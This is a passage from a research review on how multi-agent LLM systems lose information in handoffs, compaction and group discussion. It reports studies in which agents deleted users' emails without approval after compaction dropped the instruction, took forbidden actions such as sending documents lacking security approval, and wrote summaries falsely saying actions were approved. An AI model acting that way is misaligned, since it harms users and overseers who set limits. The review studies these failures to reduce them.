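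Looking only at handoffs gives nearly the opposite result. *AgentAsk* (2025) classified 824 errors that arose as one agent passed work to another. Corrupted intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing content 29.1%, ambiguous references 27.3%, and mismatches between the work and the receiving agent's role 6.8%. More than nine in ten of these errors concern the content of the message, largely because the study examined messages.

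Some researchers doubt that one list can serve every system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents a method that generates a new taxonomy from each system's own traces. The method produced 13 failure types tied to particular roles for a multi-agent programming system and none for a simple pair of solver and checker. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers only agents that keep private records and lists 20 failure modes that come from the agents' separation alone. Such lists fit their systems better but make failure rates hard to compare.

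None of these taxonomies is based on traces from commercial systems in daily use. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes the closest alternative, a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents. The catalogue records runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets, which are failures visible in billing records. Cemri and colleagues wanted to include Manus, a commercial agent that solved 60% of their programming tasks, but they did not have access to its full traces.

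### Failures that leave nothing to label

Even a complete trace cannot show a fact that no agent came across. Suppose the researcher in the purchase example had found the $40 price in an old catalogue and never opened the supplier's price page. The trace would then contain neither the $55 price nor the condition. The messages would agree with each other, the arithmetic would be right, and a labeller would have nothing to mark. Someone who knew the true cost could tell that the answer was wrong, but would not find the missing fact in the trace.

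Omissions are hard to label even when the transcript records the omitted fact. The labeller has to compare what one agent read with what another was told, and the two passages may be thousands of lines apart. Pitre and colleagues required quoted evidence for each error in their successful debates. This guards against invented errors, but it favours false statements, which can be quoted directly, over omissions.

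Stored traces may also omit which agent knew what. When He tried to count handoffs in MAST's collection, 95% of the traces from one framework, AG2, showed no change of speaker, so He had to exclude all 597 AG2 traces, more than a third of the collection. A labeller can still mark a wrong answer in such a trace, but cannot tell whether the agent that gave it had received the relevant fact.

A label does not show that the missing information would have changed the result. An agent may omit a relevant fact that the receiver would have ignored or could have found on its own. To test whether the omission mattered, a researcher has to rerun the task with the fact restored and everything else unchanged.

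## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

Several 2026 studies give agents the same unfinished task with different handoffs and compare the results. Together they show three kinds of loss.

In the purchase of 600 units, the researcher's message gave the price but left out the minimum order. Suppose it had written "$40, normally for orders above 1,000 units, but this need not hold up the purchase". The message would then have included the condition but presented it as unimportant, and the analyst would probably still use the $40. In other cases the sender has no conclusion to pass on. Suppose the supplier publishes no prices, and an agent can work out the discount rule only by comparing several old invoices. If each agent in a chain reads one invoice and passes on only its conclusions, the agents may never find the rule, even if every message is accurate.

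### Facts that drop out of a note

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that delegates programming to a subagent in free text. In one case, the program had to read a contract from a field named `file_data`. The orchestrator left that name out of its messages, and the subagent wrote code that looked for `content`, `data` or `b64` instead, so the finished program never read the contract. A single agent would have had the task's file available while writing the code. Most losses of this sort are hard to measure, but a field name either appears in a message or doesn't, so this failure can be distinguished from cases in which the orchestrator never learned the name, or the subagent received it and still made a mistake.

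Instructions about how to do a task are also easy to lose, because summaries tend to focus on the goal and the next steps. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied compaction, the automatic condensing of an agent's earlier text. A user asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act without approval. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

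The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of those 75 (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, with the same summaries, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. The omission therefore contributed to the deletions, but repeating the instruction did not always prevent them. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

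Across a wider set of tests, the compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%. Longer inputs made the loss worse. On one set of conversations, methods kept up to about 90% of instructions at 10,000 tokens, and fewer as the input grew to 100,000. Wang and colleagues built many of these inputs by joining unrelated conversations, which may make the test harder than a normal session. But in ordinary programming runs with instructions that developers had written, no method kept more than 28.6%.

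The next agent may be able to find a dropped fact again, so losing it does not always lead to a wrong result. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work this rediscovery takes. They had an agent running Qwen3.6-27B start 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They interrupted it after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and, if a test failed, after its next change. This gave 181 interruption points.

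At each point, a second agent took over the same files. It received no further information about the earlier work, the full trace, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields, such as the latest test result and remaining doubts. The table gives the median number of events (actions and tool results) the second agent needed, followed by the share of tasks solved.

| Second agent's model | Files only | Full trace | Free-form summary | Notes with fixed fields |
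|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Agents with only the files had to work out why the code had changed and often reran tests the first agent had already run. A summary or set of notes cut the median number of events by 20% to 46%, and the full trace cut it by 57% to 59%. The effect on success was smaller, and with summaries or notes it was statistically significant only for Devstral. A researcher who looked only at solved tasks would therefore miss most of the harm from a poor handoff. The solve rates include 61 interruption points at which the first agent had already fixed the problem, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking it. At the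 110 points where work remained, agents with only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6% of tasks, and the best handoff for each model raised this to 23.6% to 28.2%.

KC and Budathoki also looked at individual runs. In a repair to the testing tool pytest, the fixed-field notes left it unclear whether the earlier tests had passed. The agent with those notes failed, while the agents with the trace or the free-form summary succeeded. In a repair to the documentation tool Sphinx, only the agent with fixed-field notes succeeded. Each of these is a single run, so the differences could be due to chance.

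### When leaving out the history helps

The full trace was the most useful handoff in KC and Budathoki's experiment, but more history can also make the next agent perform worse. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied switches between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one halfway through a programming task. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They use "handoff tax" to mean a loss in quality and money compared with using one model, which is broader than the term's meaning in Anchan and Sen's model.

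In every case the second model kept the files that the first had edited. Ganz and colleagues varied only how much of the first model's history came with them. They measured how much of the gap between the two models each method recovered:

quality recovered = (solve rate after the switch − weaker model's rate) / (stronger model's rate − weaker model's rate)

A value of 0% means the switch did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the stronger one.

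| Switch | Full history | Summary by the first model | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Luna to Sol | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Opus to Haiku | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Sol to Luna | 79% | 72% | 53% |

Stronger models taking over from weaker ones did better with only the files than with the full history, while weaker models taking over from stronger ones did worse. The difference was statistically significant for all four switches, although each task ran only once per setup. These models apparently could not ignore the unhelpful parts of a long history, as an ideal reader could. Telling Opus that a different model had written the earlier messages raised its solve rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

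Passing on Haiku's full history was also expensive, at an average of $1.61 a task compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 a task, including the discarded work, and solved more tasks. By contrast, switching from Luna to Sol in the GPT pair with the full history cost $0.36 a task, less than the $0.47 for Sol alone.

These findings are compatible with KC and Budathoki's. Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from the full trace. The value of a history may depend on the task as well as the models. In web research, where earlier searches have already turned up evidence, switching from Luna to Sol with the full history recovered 95.8% of the quality gap. Omitting information from a handoff therefore hurts some receivers and helps others, and an engineer cannot predict which will happen by counting the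 facts in a message.

### Keeping a fact without keeping its force

A receiver can also have the fact it needs and fail to use it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports that a receiving model may repeat an operation even when the message correctly records it as complete. In other cases, the message itself keeps the fact but changes what the receiver has to do about it.

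*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a handoff that weakens a requirement. A reviewer agent finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff mentions the approval only as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the document.

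Sun and colleagues call the missing approval a blocker, meaning an unresolved condition that forbids an action. They record each blocker in four parts: whether the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. In the example, the agent must not send the document, security approval is missing, a security reviewer can give it, and the agent may request it. A summary that keeps only "security approval is missing" is accurate, but the next agent can't tell from it that the document must not be sent yet.

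The study used invented office tasks with fixed permissions. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, a reviewer with full information had correctly identified the blocker. A second model call wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The third call's instructions required it to choose a safe alternative if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, but allowed it to proceed if the handoff contained only a caveat. When the experimenters passed the blocker on directly, it was always preserved, and the third call never took a forbidden action. They then had models rewrite the blocker in five ways, some with several variants, and the table gives one variant of each.

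| Rewriting | Effect on the blocker | Handoffs in which the blocker lost its effect | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | Parts disappear, or a stop becomes a caveat | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Leaving approval to a later agent | A named person's duty becomes an optional check | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly calling the action low-risk | The objection fades into apparent agreement | 76.4% | 33.3% |
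| Putting the plan before the blocker | A stop becomes an adjustment to ongoing work | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing a similar past case | An old approval stands in for the missing one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The blocker lost its effect in 97.2% of the compressed handoffs, a figure that covers both dropped facts and weakened ones. In 73.6%, the description of what was missing was gone or too weak to count. So at least 23.6% of the handoffs (17 of 72) kept that description but no longer made the action wait.

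The several compression steps were also simulated. A single model call wrote every stage and the final handoff, rather than separate agents passing messages to each other. When compression used a format meant to preserve the blocker's parts, the blocker lost its effect in 27.8% of handoffs, and no forbidden actions followed.

To test whether the damaged handoffs caused the forbidden actions, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 base handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two versions of the acting agent. Without repair, the agent recognized the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. Restoring all four parts raised recognition to 99.2% and lowered forbidden actions to 0.0%. In a related test with newly written handoffs, 81.2% of runs without repair ended in a forbidden action. Restoring only the statement of what was missing lowered this to 73.4%, while restoring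 only the order to stop lowered it to 0.0%. The agents needed to know what the missing approval required of them.

This is strong evidence that the wording of the handoff changed the action, but the repair worked as well as it did partly because of the setup. The acting agent had instructions to obey explicit blockers, and the full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one. The experimenters could restore the right content because they had written the original rules, whereas an engineer working on a real system would first have to notice that something was wrong.

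### Why a harmless action can hide a damaged handoff

An engineer who checks only the final action may not notice that the handoff was faulty. Sun and colleagues kept the same 64 handoffs but told the acting agent to check for visible authorization before going ahead. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though 95.3% of the handoffs still did not present the blocker as binding. The check protected that one action, but another agent that later read the same handoff without such a check could still send the document.

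A handoff can also weaken a blocker and, by luck, lead to no forbidden action. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened the blocker in 25% of cases, but no forbidden actions followed. A procedure that Sun and colleagues call a normal handoff, with two simulated steps, weakened it in all 48 cases, and a forbidden action followed in 54.2% of them. Counting only forbidden actions would make the light summary look safe. Detecting the damage requires comparing the handoff with the original finding, because the next agent's action depends on its instructions as well as on what the handoff contains.

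Because the experimenters chose the rewritings, the study does not show how often ordinary agents weaken a requirement. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined the narrower question of how often agents, when simply asked for a summary, state permissions or restrictions that the record contradicts. In the fullest check, on new tasks, 0.1% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 1.3% from gpt-oss-20b said an action was approved when it was not. Another error, stating a restriction that did not exist, appeared in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, respectively.

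In one run, a man approved a name change and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the summary still described the change as approved on one condition. Chu reran the next agent with such false approvals replaced by neutral text. The number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu decided to pool the first 120 runs only after seeing the data, so the larger effect is less certain. The planned test of invented restrictions found no significant effect.

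Chu's rates are probably too low, because readers examined only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. The rates also exclude requirements that a summary drops or softens. Wang and colleagues' results with emails suggest that such losses are much more common, since 75 of 100 summaries lost the user's instruction without any pressure from the experimenters to drop it. Small models wrote these summaries, but agents seem to omit requirements often and only occasionally write that one doesn't apply.

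### Conclusions that no agent had reached

An honest, careful summary can still leave out a rule that its writer has not yet discovered. On most real tasks, an experimenter cannot tell whether the writer never discovered the rule or forgot to mention it, because nobody knows exactly what the writer had understood. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules.

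In one world, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation, and the second completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move in between. Nothing on the screen explains this. Each attempt, which Liu calls a life, earns up to five marks for progress. A new life keeps the rules but changes the layout, so memorizing a successful route doesn't help.

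The designer of each world states its rules in a note of at most 300 characters. All six models averaged at least 4.61 out of 5 when given that note, while none averaged more than 2.21 without any information. A note this short can therefore convey the rules well enough for the models to act on them.

Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. The single agent did better with every model. Averaged over the last four lives, gpt-6-astra scored 4.57 with its full history, 4.12 in the chain, and 2.21 with no information. The share of the gain from history that the chain lost was

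(4.57 − 4.12) / (4.57 − 2.21) ≈ 19%.

The share was 48% for gpt-5.6-luna, and the other four models fell in between. With most models, a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent had been after four lives.

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: the agent changes, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer works from the previous note instead of the original events. Liu added two conditions to separate the effects of these differences. The scores below are for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

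| Condition | What the next life starts with | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: one agent | Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |
| F: new agents, full record | The record of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| C: new agents, notes from the record | A 300-character note | The previous note and all lives so far | 3.47 |
| R: new agents, notes from notes | A 300-character note | The previous note and the latest life | 1.65 |

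Each condition differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss divides into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent had essentially no effect on the score. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and compressing it repeatedly lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra on its own ten worst worlds, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, a weaker model that also had more trouble summarizing a full record.

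### Why going back to the record helps

In these worlds, an agent may be able to discover a rule only by comparing several lives. In a single life, it might see a dim lamp, press a button and fail, which is consistent with many rules. If it doesn't know that the lamp matters, it has no reason to mention the lamp in a short note to the next agent. The next agent may then see a bright lamp and fail too, but it can't compare the two cases as it could with the full record.

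Liu checked this by grading the notes fact by fact. On the hardest worlds and a few others, late notes by gpt-6.1-sol stated 24% of the facts correctly when each writer worked from the previous note, and 47% when the writer had the same length limit but could read the whole record. This agrees with the data processing inequality, which limits only agents that work from the note alone.

The chains kept most of the facts they had but stopped improving, mainly because agents rarely supplied missing ones. Across all the worlds, a fact that was right in one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes was still right in the next 89% of the time, close to the 90% in the earlier calculation about chains of handoffs. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If a note contains a share p of the facts, gains and losses roughly balance when 0.11p = 0.14(1 − p), which gives p = 0.56. The actual share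 of correct facts rose from 30% to 50% by the fifth life and stayed there.

Asking for better notes made little difference. Liu told gpt-6.1-sol either to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, or to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. On the ten worst worlds, the scores were 1.98 with revision and 1.57 with the list, compared with 1.65 for the plain request.

Longer notes helped gpt-6.1-sol. With 1,500 characters, ordinary notes written from notes raised its score to 3.83, recovering about 84% of its loss. Short notes written from the full record had raised it only to 3.47. This matters for real systems because 300 characters is very little. The summaries in KC and Budathoki's study added roughly 2,600 characters to a typical prompt, almost nine times as much. Longer notes helped gpt-5.6-terra less. It scored 2.31 with them and 2.37 with short notes from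 the record, and more than half of its loss remained in both cases.

The recovery figures of 70% and 82% also come from worlds that Liu selected because the loss there was large. Some of that loss may have been bad luck in the original runs, which would make the new condition look better than it is. On all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61%. The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of the same size occur in software engineering or other real work. Other researchers can't yet repeat the experiment because Liu's code is not public.

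### What stronger models change

Stronger models lose a smaller share of what they learn in Liu's worlds. The two best models lost 19% and 26%, and the other four lost between 30% and 48%. The two best models lost most in worlds of machines and crafting tasks, where rules are hard to infer. Weaker models lost relatively little in the machine worlds, because they had hardly learned the rules even with their full history. They lost more in worlds about tools, care and trade, which the best models found easy.

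When one life is enough to discover a rule, the agent only has to write it down. For gpt-6.1-sol, the loss was 0.03 marks in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in worlds it solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 in worlds that took longer or remained unsolved.

Weakened requirements follow a less regular pattern. Across all of Sun and colleagues' conditions, including the undamaged controls, GPT-5.4-mini in reasoning mode weakened 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also in reasoning mode, weakened 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs. More reasoning did not always help. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% of blockers without reasoning and 17.6% with it.

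Liu's results imply that a team can easily overestimate how much a new model has improved the team's handoffs. If the team tests the model on tasks that used to be difficult but the model now understands at the first attempt, the handoff notes will look almost complete. The team would need to include tasks the new model can solve only after several attempts, and compare a chain of agents with one agent that keeps its history.

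## Information that an agent holds and does not pass on

An agent withholds information when it holds something relevant and does not pass it on, whether or not it intends to hide it. In one of the runs that Cemri and colleagues describe, a phone agent could read the required username format but never told its supervisor agent. The supervisor did not ask, and repeated attempts to log in failed. The format was still available to the phone agent when it wrote its messages, unlike a fact that disappears when software condenses a long history.

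An agent may keep a fact to itself because nothing in its view indicates that the other agent lacks it. It may also not recognize that the fact is relevant to the other agent's task. In some systems, nobody asks for the fact, or the software provides no channel for sending it. An agent may also withhold a fact on purpose because disclosing it would work against its goal.

A trace shows whether the agents had a channel and whether another agent asked for the information. In the username run, they had a channel and nobody asked, but the trace does not show why the phone agent did not volunteer the format. Researchers can separate some of the causes by changing the conditions, for example by telling agents that their information differs or by asking them for facts. None of the experiments below gave an agent a reason to hide anything, so they provide no evidence about how often agents withhold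 facts on purpose.

### Four private facts about an evacuation

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, ICML 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions based on a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. The facts that all members have favour a wrong option, but combining the facts that only individual members have reveals the right one. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

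In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village and choose where to evacuate it. All four read the same facts about three destinations. A bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, but a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school there is usable but lacks privacy. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also has one fact that the others don't have.

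| Agent | Private fact | What follows when agents combine the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact: the bridge will flood, which rules out West City |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | With agent 1's fact: the same |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | With agent 4's fact: the fire blocks the tunnel route, which rules out East Town |
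| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | With agent 3's fact: the same |

The right answer is North Hill, by the driveway. Agent 1's fact even sounds reassuring to anyone who hasn't heard about the dam. The task therefore combines two causes of withholding. An agent has no sign that the others lack its fact, and it has little reason to think the fact matters.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only some of them. This left 57 of the 200. The filter makes it easier to attribute failures to the division of information, but the resulting scores do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, where the shared facts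 may not point to a wrong answer.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents with the facts divided among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%, which was 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

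In HiddenBench, the weaker groups tended to agree on an option before agents had shared their private facts, and the deciding facts may never enter the discussion. Agents in better groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for others. In the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, by contrast, groups sometimes overrode a right answer they had read.

On the three hand-written tasks, people in groups of four chose correctly 38.5% of the time after a 15-minute chat, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 23.3% of the time after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the pre-discussion score and the all-facts score for people, and about 31% for the agents.

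Larger groups generally did worse. With GPT-4.1, groups of three reached 51.4% after discussion, and groups of seven only 2.3%. A larger group has more private facts to bring out, because every agent holds at least one. However, groups of six scored higher (28.3%) than groups of five (18.0%). Each group size had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, so some of the differences may come from the tasks.

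### Telling agents to share, and asking them for facts

Li and colleagues then changed the conditions to find out where the groups went wrong. On the three hand-written tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information was unequal raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Agents that had all the facts from the start scored 73.3%. So agents withheld some facts because they didn't know that others lacked them, but even a direct instruction to share closed only about half the gap. One reason may be that the standard instructions limited each message to one or two sentences, while an agent in the evacuation task had eight facts.

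The researchers also used 18 tasks to test three changes to the discussion itself. In one, a secretary agent summarized in each round what the others had disclosed. In another, the software added all of an agent's facts to its first message.

The third was a structured protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain. Agents were not told that their information differed.

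| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software discloses every fact | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always chose correctly when the discussion included every fact, so they could combine the facts. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to that accuracy with the structured protocol, which suggests that its agents often withheld facts because nothing in the discussion prompted them to share. But the protocol changes several things at once, and Li and colleagues did not test them separately. On the three hand-written tasks, simply instructing one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

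A secretary cannot reveal a fact that no agent has mentioned, so its effect on Gemini means that either Gemini agents had already disclosed many of the deciding facts and then failed to use them, or the summaries prompted further disclosures. Withholding may therefore account for less of Gemini's failure than of GPT-4.1's.

The protocol's gains are also hard to generalize because the starting scores on the 18 tasks were so low. Without any intervention, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on these tasks, compared with 55.0% on the full benchmark. The smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 4.3%, compared with 39.4% on the full benchmark, and the protocol raised its score on the 18 tasks to 74.3%. The sample was probably harder than the full benchmark, or the set-up differed. Even so, both models scored higher on the 18 tasks with the protocol than on the full benchmark without it.

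### Agents that receive the facts and still get the answer wrong

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which the need to share was much more obvious. Each agent receives an equal part of the data for a computation, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, and must submit the answer for the full data. The instructions explain the structure of the task and how to communicate, and the agents decide what to send to whom. The benchmark has 30 tasks and groups of 2 to 100 agents.

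The agents communicated actively, often in a sensible pattern. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which collected the results. Even so, the average success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Success was lower in larger groups and on tasks that required more exchange. On the hardest tasks, two GPT-OSS-120B agents succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent with the same data. Groups of 50 never succeeded, compared with 26.7% for a single agent.

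According to the logs, agents in 86 of 301 labelled runs (28.6%) received all the data but computed the wrong answer, for example 619 instead of 620. This differs from withholding because the error occurs after the message arrives. Forcing agents to disclose more would fix most HiddenBench failures but not these errors. An engineer can distinguish the two by checking whether the receiver's view contains the necessary facts.

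Silo-Bench also reports failures to gather information. In 37.2% of the labelled runs, agents submitted an answer too early. One agent in a group of 100 had contacted only 28 others when it answered 208 instead of the correct 114. In 29.9% of runs, the agents did not agree on an answer. A run can fall into more than one category, so the percentages overlap.

Liu and colleagues consider combining information the main difficulty, partly because agents often came close to the right answer. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers and 62.0% on full correctness. Nearly correct answers are weaker evidence than the logs, because an agent that never received one of 100 parts of the data can also come close by adding up the other 99.

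### What an orchestrator tells each subagent

An orchestrator can withhold information when it writes a brief, as in the purchase example, where the researcher never learned that the firm wanted 600 units. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this step by itself. A model received a list of two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information, such as a project's background, instructions for a programmer and instructions for a reviewer, and had to give each role exactly the pieces it needed. One piece was always a distractor that no subagent needed, such as advice on how to write prompts.

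The model did this in two ways, by listing the pieces of information for each role and, separately, by writing the briefs. Across 110 scenarios, 33 commercial models got everything right in an average of 17.2% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%. An attempt failed if any role missed a piece it needed or received one it did not need, so these figures measure more than withholding. The share of needed pieces that reached the right roles is a better measure of withholding.

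| Model | Attempts with everything right | Needed pieces in the lists | Needed pieces in the written briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.4% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 94.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8% | 63.8% | 63.9% |

The first three models omitted only about 4% to 7% of the needed pieces, but small omission rates can still affect many runs. If a set of briefs must include 20 pieces and each has an independent 5% chance of being omitted, about 64% of such sets (1 − 0.95²⁰) lack at least one piece.

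Comparing the two formats also helps to separate the causes of omissions. Claude Sonnet 5 usually listed the right pieces for each role but then left many of them out of the briefs, so its omissions were not simply due to misjudging who needed what. Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted over a third of the needed pieces in both formats. The scoring rule checks for distinctive phrases and may count a good paraphrase as an omission, although it matched human labels in 99.4% of 716 checked cases.

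Models often left out background that several roles needed. Depending on the layout, they omitted it for 17.3% to 44.9% of reviewer roles and 12.1% to 38.7% of the roles that produced the work. Sun and colleagues suggest that background is easy to misplace because it doesn't belong to one obvious role. A reviewer without it may have clear instructions but be unable to judge whether the work meets its purpose. The study scored the briefs but did not run any subagents with them, so it is unknown how often this would spoil a result.

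*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes Cognition's coding agent Devin, which can act as a manager, dividing a large task and starting other Devins to work on the parts. According to Yan, agents assume that they share state with these subagents when they do not. A manager that assumes this would write a brief as if the subagent could read the manager's conversation.

By default, subagents also do not send messages to the manager for it to pass on to the others. If one subagent finds that a test server is down, the others may each spend time finding the same fault unless the first reports it and the manager forwards the report. Devin has a channel for such messages, so the lack of one cannot explain why subagents do not send them.

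Yan attributes it to training, saying that models have not practised in settings where they needed to send such messages. This explanation is plausible, but Cognition published no experiment to test it and no figures for how often either problem occurs. The company says each problem took dedicated work to fix and that it is still improving on them. It lists as an open question how a subagent should bring up a discovery that ought to change the other agents' work.

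### Results for newer models

Recent results show that agents have become markedly better at obtaining information from others, but there is much less evidence that they volunteer it. Withholding may therefore not diminish as language models improve.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 18 customer-service tasks. In one condition, the agent sent every request to a single assistant that held all the service records and tools. In another, the records and tools were divided among six specialists. The specialists did not announce what they held and never referred the agent to one another, so the agent had to find the right one by asking.

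Dividing the records and tools lowered the success rate by 63 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 30 for GPT-5.4, and 11 each for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because there were so few tasks, the two 11-point drops are uncertain by more than 20 points in either direction, so the true loss could be zero or about 30 points. Runs that ended without the necessary information fell from 37 of 54 with GPT-5.2 to 10 of 54 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

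The improvement could come from better questions, but Hsu and Lu caution that their data do not distinguish a poor request from a poor reply. GPT-5.5 played the specialists throughout. Because the specialists only answered questions within their own areas, the experiment did not test whether a newer agent would mention a useful fact unprompted.

HiddenBench does test this, and Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report results on it for 12 open-weight models. Groups of agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, chose correctly in 43.1% of tasks when they spoke in a fixed order, compared with 95.4% when every agent had all the facts. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did slightly better in discussion, at 46.7%. The largest Qwen3 model was much better than the smallest at using the facts, scoring 82.6% compared with 35.9% when every agent had all of them, but only a little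 better at bringing them out in discussion, after which it scored 28.2% compared with 18.5%.

Babu and colleagues then added a controller, software that follows the discussion, chooses who speaks next and tells that agent what to contribute. It can request new evidence, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, challenge the leading answer, or call on an agent that has said little. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 100% accuracy with two of the four controller versions. Removing the option to call on quieter agents caused the largest average drop in accuracy. This supports the finding from the structured protocol that agents often disclose a deciding fact when something prompts them to.

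The size of the improvement is less certain because the two sets of runs probably did not cover the same tasks. The controllers' scores are all multiples of 1/45, while those for the fixed order are not. The controller also simulates the result of every possible request before choosing one, which would add computation in a real system.

PerspectiveGap shows no clear trend toward fuller briefs among recent large models. GPT-5.4 included 95.6% of the needed pieces in its briefs, GPT-5.5 included 92.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol included 94.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 included 94.4% and Opus 4.8 included 94.2%. These rates leave limited room for improvement, and the remaining omissions may be hard to remove. More reasoning effort did not reliably help either. On 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 wrote a fully correct set of briefs 63.3% of the time at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort.

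## Conflicting assumptions between agents working in parallel

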